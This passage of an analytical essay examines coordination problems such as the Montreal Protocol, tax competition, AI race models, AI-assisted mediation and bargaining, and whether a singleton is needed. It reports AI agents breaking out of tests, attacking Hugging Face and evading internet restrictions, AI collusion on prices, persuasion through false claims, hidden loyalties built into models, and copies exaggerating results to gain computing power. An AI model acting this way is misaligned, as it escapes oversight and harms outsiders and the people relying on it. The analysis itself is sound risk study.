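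The treaty avoided the fate of the 301 farms partly by making it expensive to stay out. It took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no country had to go first. Members then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem than the lake, though. American government estimates from the 1980s put its cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefit at $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, so the United States, unlike a fish farmer on the lake, stood to gain by acting alone.

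Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been near zero, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Investigators could detect the problem from the air, without access to any factory, but it still took them about six years.

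Tax competition is closer to a real trap. A country can attract multinational firms by taxing their profits less than its neighbours do. The average official tax rate on company profits worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 24% in the early 2020s. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because governments also cut the deductions firms could claim.

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million a year should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. Suppose a firm reports $100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges 5%. Its home country can collect the missing $10 million, and if it doesn't, other countries where the firm does business can. Leaving aside some allowances for staff and buildings, the firm pays $15 million either way. The haven then gains nothing by keeping its rate at 5% and might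 as well collect the full 15% itself.

This design works against a small haven, but it failed against the United States. In January 2025 the Trump administration declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. The other members of the G7 gave way that June. In January 2026 a group of 147 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let other governments collect the missing tax, because the United States has its own minimum tax. Governments can still charge those firms 15% on profits they report locally.

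The minimum tax therefore survives with a large exception for the country that had the most power to retaliate. The United States wanted the Montreal Protocol, so that agreement never had to withstand American opposition. Such agreements can discipline small countries that defect, but neither case is evidence that they can bind a superpower that wants to leave.

### A race for a single prize

Countries tax firms and produce chemicals year after year, so a country that breaks an agreement puts its future dealings with the others at risk. Whoever builds the first extremely powerful AI might have no future dealings to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build such an AI as a single contest.

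In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random skill *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less skilled team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

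Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *es* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Having more teams or more enmity between them reduces safety. A larger *μ* increases safety, because teams gain less by skipping precautions when skill decides the race.

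If everyone's skill is public, the leader has to worry only about the second-place team, which trails by a gap *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. It has no reason to do so if *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of the leader's success. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as *Δ*/*e*, which is close to zero when the two teams are nearly level.

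The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk of disaster or leaves it at zero. Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. The less skilled teams then take most of the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. At a *μ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

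In the model, teams' ignorance about skill is never more dangerous than knowledge of it, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see some value in secrecy about progress, but they add that secrecy can make trust and agreement harder. Any agreement to be careful would need a different kind of information, about each team's precautions, which outsiders could verify.

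Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and any chance to retaliate, so it shows how bad a race could be without those restraints.

### Restraint by one company at a time

The AI developer Anthropic had a policy that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A fish farmer on Alexander's lake could give a similar reason for not running the only filter, since he would bear an expense that his competitors avoided.

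Two developers did pause some of their work later that year, after accidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said it then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

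In September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, so OpenAI was giving up time while its rivals moved ahead. But it had strong reasons of its own to stop, because its systems were attacking outsiders and a senator had opened an investigation. It also decides for itself when the pause ends. A company may pause to repair a fault that could ruin it and still refuse to slow down for a risk that falls mostly on everyone else.

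### Promises, and what would make them binding

In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, and pointed out that Meta had chosen on its own to delay a model over safety.

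A training run inside a private data centre doesn't leave a trace in the air as CFC-11 does, so evaluators could help detect hidden cheating. They would be most effective if they could publish their findings on a company's precautions. But only the first of Amodei's proposals had firm commitments behind it, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", can't bind the companies, though researchers who are willing to resign have more influence than most people who sign letters.

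On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The accord resembles the Filter Pact before Steve became king. Companies give up little by signing it, and a company that breaks it loses some reputation. The signatories would also struggle to add a limit on speed by themselves, because rivals that agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Some binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, mostly require developers to assess, manage and disclose risks. As of early October 2026, no enforceable agreement limited how fast the leading companies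 could build more capable systems.

An American law could supply one, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, and neither side had accepted a limit on development.

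Talks like these can lead to firm commitments. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer, but two years later they agreed to the Montreal cuts. However, coordination may come too slowly for AI. Alanya's fishers needed more than a decade to get their rules right, and AI developers now release major models within weeks of one another.

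More encouragingly, only a handful of companies and two governments control most of the leading AI work, and inspectors could look for the chips and power stations behind the largest training runs. If rivals can copy each advance within months, the race has many rounds, and anyone who cheats in one can expect to lose access to chips, customers or shared research in the next. But if either government believes that the first superintelligence will let its owner suppress everyone else, it has a reason to cheat just before superintelligence is built, even after years of keeping its promises.

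## Whether advanced AI makes human coordination easier or harder

Even when nobody expects to win a race outright, coordination has to meet Alexander's two conditions: the coordinators must hold most of the force, and their rules must remain enforceable. Advanced AI could make either condition fail. It could also help people reach agreements that are now too hard to negotiate or too easy to cheat on.

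### Untraceable markets since 2014

In 2014 Alexander worried that people were already undermining the second condition by building untraceable and unstoppable ways to sell things. He expected civilisation to regret this after a few disasters with bioweapons or nanotechnology.

Police have coped better than he feared. Bitcoin, the currency of most early online drug markets, records every payment on a public ledger, so investigators who link one address to a person can often trace that person's other payments. Police shut down two of the largest markets, AlphaBay in 2017 and Hydra in 2022. That year, American officials also seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion that hackers had stolen from an exchange six years earlier.

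But some of these tools are unstoppable. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Nobody, not even its developers, could switch off its core software, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction code that nobody owns or controls. A jury convicted one of the developers the following year. Governments can still punish people who build such tools, even when they can't withdraw the tools. AI models that anyone can download raise the same problem, because a developer who discovers that a model is dangerous can't recall the copies.

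### Five steps that all have to work

Coordination takes at least five steps: finding a shared interest, bargaining over who gives up what, making credible promises, detecting anyone who breaks them, and enforcing the agreement. Forethought expects near-term AI to help with several of these by making it much easier for groups to find deals, work through disagreements and hold one another to account.

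If AI makes some steps of coordination easier but others harder, the net gain may be small. Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the rest, so an attempt at coordination succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of the first two steps to 95%, the overall rate rises to 19%. If it also halves the chance of successful enforcement, the overall rate is only 10%.

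### Finding shared interests

The best evidence that AI can help people coordinate concerns the first step, finding common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements. People chose between them and criticised the winner, and the system drafted new statements in response.

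Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%, modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference. The machine also took seconds, while human mediators took minutes, and groups ended up less divided than they began. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the machine's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them more than that. Their team includes people who built the machine, so they are not neutral judges of it.

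People may not want such help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, though the survey didn't show them what an AI mediator could produce.

Reading and writing statements also takes time, so a newer approach sends an AI agent to deliberate in each person's place. Low, Duys and colleagues opened a public website for this, which had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when they reported on it in *Habermolt* (2026). Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from general memory of a user (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than when agents first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, but the results suggest that the agents' opinions came partly from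 the model instead of from their users. If so, millions of people could appear to agree because their agents share a model.

Mediation also helps only when people don't already know what they have in common. Alexander's fish farmers already know they all want clean water, so even a well-drafted statement saying so wouldn't get any of them to turn on a filter.

### Persuasion

An AI that can find words a group will accept can probably also find words that move the group toward what somebody else wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point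 scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage came largely from speed. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Without those limits, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

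The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

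A single conversation is therefore unlikely to win over an electorate, but an AI that people talk to every day has many more chances to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could go to the companies that supply the models even if everyone has equal access to them, because suppliers decide which positions their models promote. The same technology could help a small charity that can't afford fundraisers. But false claims that persuade as well as true ones do are a serious problem for coordination, because people may unite around an interest they don't share.

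### Bargaining at almost no cost

Once people know what they want, they have to agree on terms. On the lake, a farmer who turns on his filter loses $299 a month, and each of the other 999 farms gains $1. If each of them paid him 50 cents, everyone would be better off. But if the negotiation takes more than about 70 cents' worth of each neighbour's time, it uses up the $700 net gain.

Economists call such expenses transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap enough, polluters and their neighbours could settle many disputes privately. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make it cheap enough. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) describes a world in which everyone has an agent that uses their preferences to negotiate with millions of others. If a child on your street has asthma, the price for a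 delivery lorry to use the street might rise, and the lorry's agent would either pay the residents or choose another route. When a factory owner wants to increase emissions, ten thousand poor residents could form a coalition almost instantly.

AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf would help most where groups are large. Five firms form only 10 pairs that might need to talk, while a thousand farms form 499,500. Agents could also consider combinations of promises that no human negotiator would have time to examine.

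Even when communication is easy, people can still hide what they would accept. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100,000 to build on a street where ten homeowners would each accept $5,000. If every homeowner asks for $11,000, hoping for more of the remaining $50,000, the deal fails. Krier suggests that homeowners privately tell a bargaining club the least they would accept, and that the club then makes one offer at a common price. He says homeowners wouldn't gain by exaggerating. But if everyone has to consent, the common price must be at least as high as the highest minimum reported, so exaggerating can raise it.

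In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite modelled this problem in a group where people know only their own valuations and anyone can veto the deal. They showed that as the group grows, the chance that it agrees on a worthwhile project can fall towards zero. Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so that someone who says his house is worth $10 million has to pay tax on $10 million. That would discourage exaggeration, but the bargainers would still need a government to impose the tax.

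Krier accepts that courts must enforce these deals and that the starting rights matter. A poor farmer who owns the right to clean air may sell it cheaply because he needs cash. The system also can't put a price on releasing a deadly pathogen. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog added that someone with a better agent might cheat the payment system and bribe the enforcer.

Another reader observed that some transaction costs are useful. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant wanted the job, but with AI, writing one takes almost no effort. Offers to compromise could lose their meaning in the same way if AI agents made thousands a day.

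### Promises that others can believe

Economic agents built on current language models don't cooperate just because they understand a dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six recent models on four games, including this version of the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
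| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single round, defecting earns each player 1 more whatever the other does, and the models consistently defected. Other versions of the game added arrangements that let selfish players cooperate, such as a binding contract. If the contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. It earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

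A mediator can achieve the same result without any payment. Players may let it choose for them, and it announces in advance that it will cooperate if both players let it choose and defect if only one does. A player never does worse by handing over the choice than by defecting, and if both hand it over, they earn 2 each.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play also helped, but far less when partners kept changing. In a simulated population where the more successful models spread, cooperation became more common under these arrangements. Selection, which removes generosity from Alexander's rats, can therefore favour cooperation if the rules already make cheating unprofitable.

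The experiment's software enforced every contract automatically, but in real life enforcement is the hard part. AI might make some promises easier to check. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that if programs can read each other's code, they can cooperate even when they interact only once, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. But nobody can yet reliably predict a large neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers, and its owner may replace it the day after an inspection. Binding promises can also do harm, because an extortionist's threat is more credible if a machine is certain to carry it out.

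### Catching cheats

Faster detection of violations makes agreements easier to sustain, as it did for the fish farmers. AI could continuously search satellite images, shipping records and accounts, and help inspectors examine code that would take people years to read.

Researchers have proposed ways to verify agreements about AI itself. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the training a developer had declared. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They warned that engineers had not yet built or seriously tested many of the technologies.

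Random checks could be effective if inspectors knew where the chips were. Suppose a developer with 100,000 registered chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden project. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. But if better methods let the developer do the same work with 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%. The checks would also miss any unregistered chips.

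Rivals may also refuse inspections that would expose their secrets. An AI inspector could in principle examine both sides' data, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then delete the data. One reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks a neutral intermediary that both sides trusted would allow deals that nobody currently attempts. The two sides would first have to agree on who should build the inspector and how to check it for hidden loyalties.

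AI can also weaken evidence. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with faked colleagues. In treaty disputes, forgery can help guilty parties as well as accusers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has cheated, and a convincing video would surface 90% of the time if it had and 1% of the time if it hadn't. Seeing the video should raise the estimate to 91%. If forgery increased that 1% to 30%, the video should raise the estimate only to 25%, and the country could plausibly deny cheating. Physical measurements by several independent laboratories, like the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions, are much harder to fake.

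### Enforcement at machine speed

Software can do damage in seconds, but courts and diplomats take weeks to respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. Exchanges responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far. Agreements between agents could similarly use automatic penalties, provided people decide the rules beforehand and can correct mistakes afterwards. An automatic military response to a suspected violation would be far more dangerous, because the suspicion might be wrong.

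Alexander's first condition also doesn't specify who coordinates. A government with automated police could meet it and still enforce rules its citizens hate. Krier concedes that no outside court can make a ruler keep a promise. He hopes public records and automated audits would make broken promises politically damaging, but these help only while the public can still punish the ruler.

### AI agents sharing a fishery

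Agents may also have to coordinate among themselves. GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gave groups of language models a shared resource such as a fishery. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own laws. Five agents shared a lake for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents could take 50 fish a round indefinitely and needed only 35. They could propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and they then had to live under the laws that passed.

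Rehm ran the experiment with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. None is among the strongest models available in October 2026.

| Conditions | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Plenty of fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty of fish, own laws | 75.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0% |
| Too few fish, own laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, own laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
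| Too few fish, own laws and a shared reserve | 27.5% |

With plenty of fish, self-government seemed to help, though after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference could have been chance. With too few fish, it saved only one run in 40. Agents often proposed expelling a member so the rest could survive, but they rarely passed such a law when the preview named the victim. In a separate test of the same law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the victim at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

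Agents with a reserve of 100 fish hardly ever proposed expulsions, and ten of their eleven successful runs kept all five members, whereas every successful run with extended reasoning involved a smaller group. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that Alexander's brakes depend on one another. People who still have a surplus can compensate those who lose from an agreement, while people at subsistence may have to decide who goes without.

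AI agents can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximize the group's revenue by sharing information, which took nothing from the sender. Groups running OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperators, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its agents could do the tasks but weren't sharing enough. A small bonus for sharing helped models that shared too little. The study covered only eight models, all from 2025, which is too few to establish whether more capable models generally cooperate less.

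### Cooperation against outsiders

Better cooperation among AI agents can harm people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a danger alongside miscoordination and conflict. For example, two firms whose agents reliably cooperate can raise prices for customers who have no say in the agreement.

Pricing software can learn to do this without instructions. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market and settled above the competitive level. When one algorithm undercut the other, both cut their prices for a while, then gradually raised them again. This is a milder version of the grim trigger from the fish farms, and the algorithms sustained it without communicating. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that pricing agents built on language models could also reach high prices, and that innocuous-looking changes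 to their instructions affected how high those prices were.

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, which is weaker evidence than a record of which stations used it. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and an agreement is hard to prove when two programs have learned not to undercut each other.

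The harm could extend beyond prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If an AI inspector cooperates with the systems it is supposed to monitor, adding more inspectors may not help, especially if they are copies of one model.

### Who benefits first

AI already helps most with drafting, searching for deals and exchanging information. It may soon help a lot with detecting violations, but only where people agree to inspections and can trust the evidence. Commitment and enforcement still depend mainly on institutions that can make a powerful party keep its word, so the optimists' case is weakest when a superpower or an AI company wants to leave an agreement.

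Companies and governments with plenty of computing power will probably gain these abilities before the public does. They can pay for the best agents, and a firm's managers can adopt one without persuading millions of people to join them. Large, scattered groups have more to gain in the long run, because they now face the highest transaction costs. But they may get their agents from the companies they want to bargain with, which would create a conflict of interest, as when a shop supplies the shopper's agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of the economics of AI agents, argues that outcomes will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

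### How to settle the dispute

Researchers could give AI mediators and bargaining agents to some real groups, such as neighbours who share a water supply, and leave similar groups without them. The important result would be how many agreements people were still keeping a year later, since Alexander's farmers can all sign a pact and break it the next month. Giving one side a weaker agent would show how much of the gain goes to whoever can afford the better one.

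Verification methods should be tested in a contest between inspectors and people who try to hide a training run from them. The organisers should publish how often the inspectors catch a violation, how often they accuse an innocent developer, and how long they take to reach a finding. They should repeat the contest as chips and training methods improve, because a system that takes six months to find a violation is little use if those improvements let developers train a dangerous model in three.

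To check for collusion, regulators could compare prices before and after competing sellers adopt agents, using records of which model each seller uses. Experiments like Rehm's should also include the newest models and people outside the group who are harmed by its decisions, since a group of agents might preserve its own fishery by dumping waste in someone else's.

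## Whether values need a single controlling superintelligence

A group that looks after its own fishery can still ruin its neighbour's, or lose to a neighbour that takes less care. Alexander concludes that only a single power ruling everywhere can end the race to the bottom, and he expects that power to be a superintelligence. His conclusion combines three claims that a reader could accept or reject separately: that some restraint has to cover the whole world, that a single agent has to supply it, and that this agent would protect human values.

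### What Alexander and Bostrom argue

Alexander argues for worldwide restraint because a community that restrains only itself still has to compete with outsiders. It can lose to them, give up its restraint, or spend more and more of its resources keeping them out, which leaves less for the life it wanted to protect.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races and a scramble to colonise space. He also worries that one group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else. A singleton formed beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

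Alexander's singleton has to be a superintelligence because, he says, a superintelligence would hold more than half of the world's force, so humans couldn't coordinate against it. Bostrom's much looser definition could cover a world republic, or a treaty organisation strong enough to stop any member from leaving and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. Even a superintelligent singleton might limit itself to keeping the peace, so that people hardly noticed it.

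Bostrom's most unusual candidate is a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose following the code costs a trader $3 a deal, and followers offer terms worth an extra $10 to anyone they believe is also a follower. If they can always tell, joining pays once more than 30% of traders follow the code. If they judge correctly only 80% of the time, cheats sometimes get the better terms and followers sometimes miss out, so the threshold rises to 50%. At 65% accuracy, joining never pays. The code also gives a power that wants nothing from its followers no reason to join.

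Under this broad definition, any arrangement that could stop every race, including one between its strongest members, would already be a singleton. A singleton is therefore almost necessary by definition, but that gives no reason to think it must be a single mind.

The claim that the winner would protect human values has the least support. Alexander says that a superintelligence could let those values flourish if it shared them, which leaves open how likely it is to share them. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but says it could be good, bad or neutral.

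### Restraint without one mind in charge

People may also not need to stop every race. Treaties can stop particular ones, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs, though they have trouble binding a superpower that wants to leave.

Secure property could protect some values while competition continued elsewhere. Alexander points out that rats racing to fill an island don't set part of it aside for artists. But people create nature reserves. If the artistic rats owned a tenth of an island that can feed ten thousand rats, and could keep the others out, a thousand of them could go on making art. They would have to limit their numbers, or competition would start again inside their territory. They would also need someone to enforce the boundary, perhaps neighbours who wanted their own boundaries respected.

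Limits on copying AI workers would remove one of the main causes of the race. Each country could license chips at home and inspect the others' data centres. This is more practical than counting copied files, because few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the smallest features on these chips. The limits would weaken if countries built supply chains hidden from inspectors, or if much older chips became good enough.

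Technology that favours defence needs the least agreement. Alexander's figure of just over half of the world's force assumes that attackers and defenders are equally effective. If an attacker needs *k* times the defender's force, then conquering everyone else together takes a share of at least

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

When *k* is 3, that is 75%. An aggressor could manage with less by attacking its neighbours one at a time while the rest stood aside.

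The same advantage protects a country that breaks the rules. With *k* at 3, the rest of the world combined couldn't stop a country with more than a quarter of all force from building a dangerous AI or abusing its own citizens. Strong borders also don't stop pollution or a pathogen. Defence therefore works best against conquest, and harms that spread need some other arrangement.

### How far ahead one developer could get

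Alexander's hope for a single winner depends on one AI getting far ahead of the others. Developers' past leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led most comparisons for about a year after its release in March 2023, until rivals such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that did about as well as o1 on maths and programming tests.

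Public releases can hide a private lead, because companies may test models for months before releasing them and never release some at all. Past releases also don't show whether a small lead would stay small. If the leading company's nearest rival always reaches each level of research capacity two months later, the leader's advantage depends on how fast that capacity is growing.

| Time for capacity to double | Leader's capacity relative to its rival's |
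|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 1 week | About 400 times |

A lead that hardly matters now could become enormous if AI took over AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists such feedback loops among the mechanisms that seem "decently likely".

The advantage would also be temporary unless the leader used it. Once growth slowed, a rival two months behind would close most of the gap. It might catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model or hiring its staff. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up with the first developer of AGI, an AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

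The leader would therefore have to turn a short lead in research into control over other countries, many of which have nuclear weapons or allies that do. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test in 1949, and it didn't use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence might find ways to disarm rivals that nobody had in the 1940s, but a huge advantage in research doesn't by itself create a singleton.

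### Why a king still competes

A monarch seems to escape the competition for votes and jobs that keeps ordinary governments from acting as gardeners. Alexander, who gives Saudi Arabia as an example, calls the monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer" who has permanently won every competition and is free to do what is best.

Real monarchs are much less secure. In November 2017, the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had princes, ministers and businessmen detained. The government said it was fighting corruption, but one of the detained princes had commanded the National Guard, a separate army that could have supported a rival.

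Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every ruler depends on supporters, such as generals and officials, who could back somebody else, and that dictators depend on fewer of them. Suppose a ruler has $1 million, which he could spend on an irrigation project worth $20 to each of a million people. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can pay each of them $10,000, and a rival who promised them irrigation would not win them over. If he needs half a million voters, he can give them only $2 each, so the project wins more support. The ruler has a reason to choose the project once he needs more than 50,000 supporters.

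Putting one person in charge therefore doesn't end competition. It can concentrate it among a few people whose interests differ from everybody else's.

### Rulers who no longer need supporters

AI could make Alexander's ideal monarch more realistic by replacing the generals, police and officials who might desert him. This would free him from buying their loyalty, but also remove one of the few limits on what he could do to everyone else.

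*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger and describes plots that don't require the AI to have goals of its own. A head of state might procure military AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into an AI, which could pass it on when it helped to train its successors. A company's leaders might have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's, giving them the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists and hackers.

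Hadshar also worries about slower routes. In one scenario she discussed with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that also studies global risks, the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and then the world. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she warned that growing inequality and a declining public ability to understand events could be as dangerous as a coup, because people might never see a clear moment to resist.

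Several proposed defences keep anyone from having sole control. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that companies monitor how their own staff use AI and restrict models that will follow any instruction. It also suggests giving several organisations access to powerful systems, but warns that wide access is dangerous too. For example, terrorists could also use a model that helps a court resist a president.

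*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. A full argument also has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why nobody could correct it. Automated police and armies seem to explain much of why nobody could, because they would let a ruler ignore elections and mutinies.

### A ruler made of many copies

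Alexander's gardener is a machine, so it might have no generals to satisfy. But running a world would probably take millions of copies working on different tasks, and something would have to decide how much computing power each received. Suppose copies that reported better results received more, and a few exaggerated their results enough that their computing power grew 1% a week faster than the others'. If they began with 1% of the total, they would have half of it in about nine years.

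An AI has better defences against competition among its copies than a body has against cancer. It could fix each copy's share of resources in advance, or regularly replace every copy with the original. But replacement would erase what the copies had learned on the job, unless the AI could separate new knowledge from new goals. Competition inside a singleton therefore looks easier to control than competition between countries, provided that the central system tries to control it and can detect when copies exaggerate.

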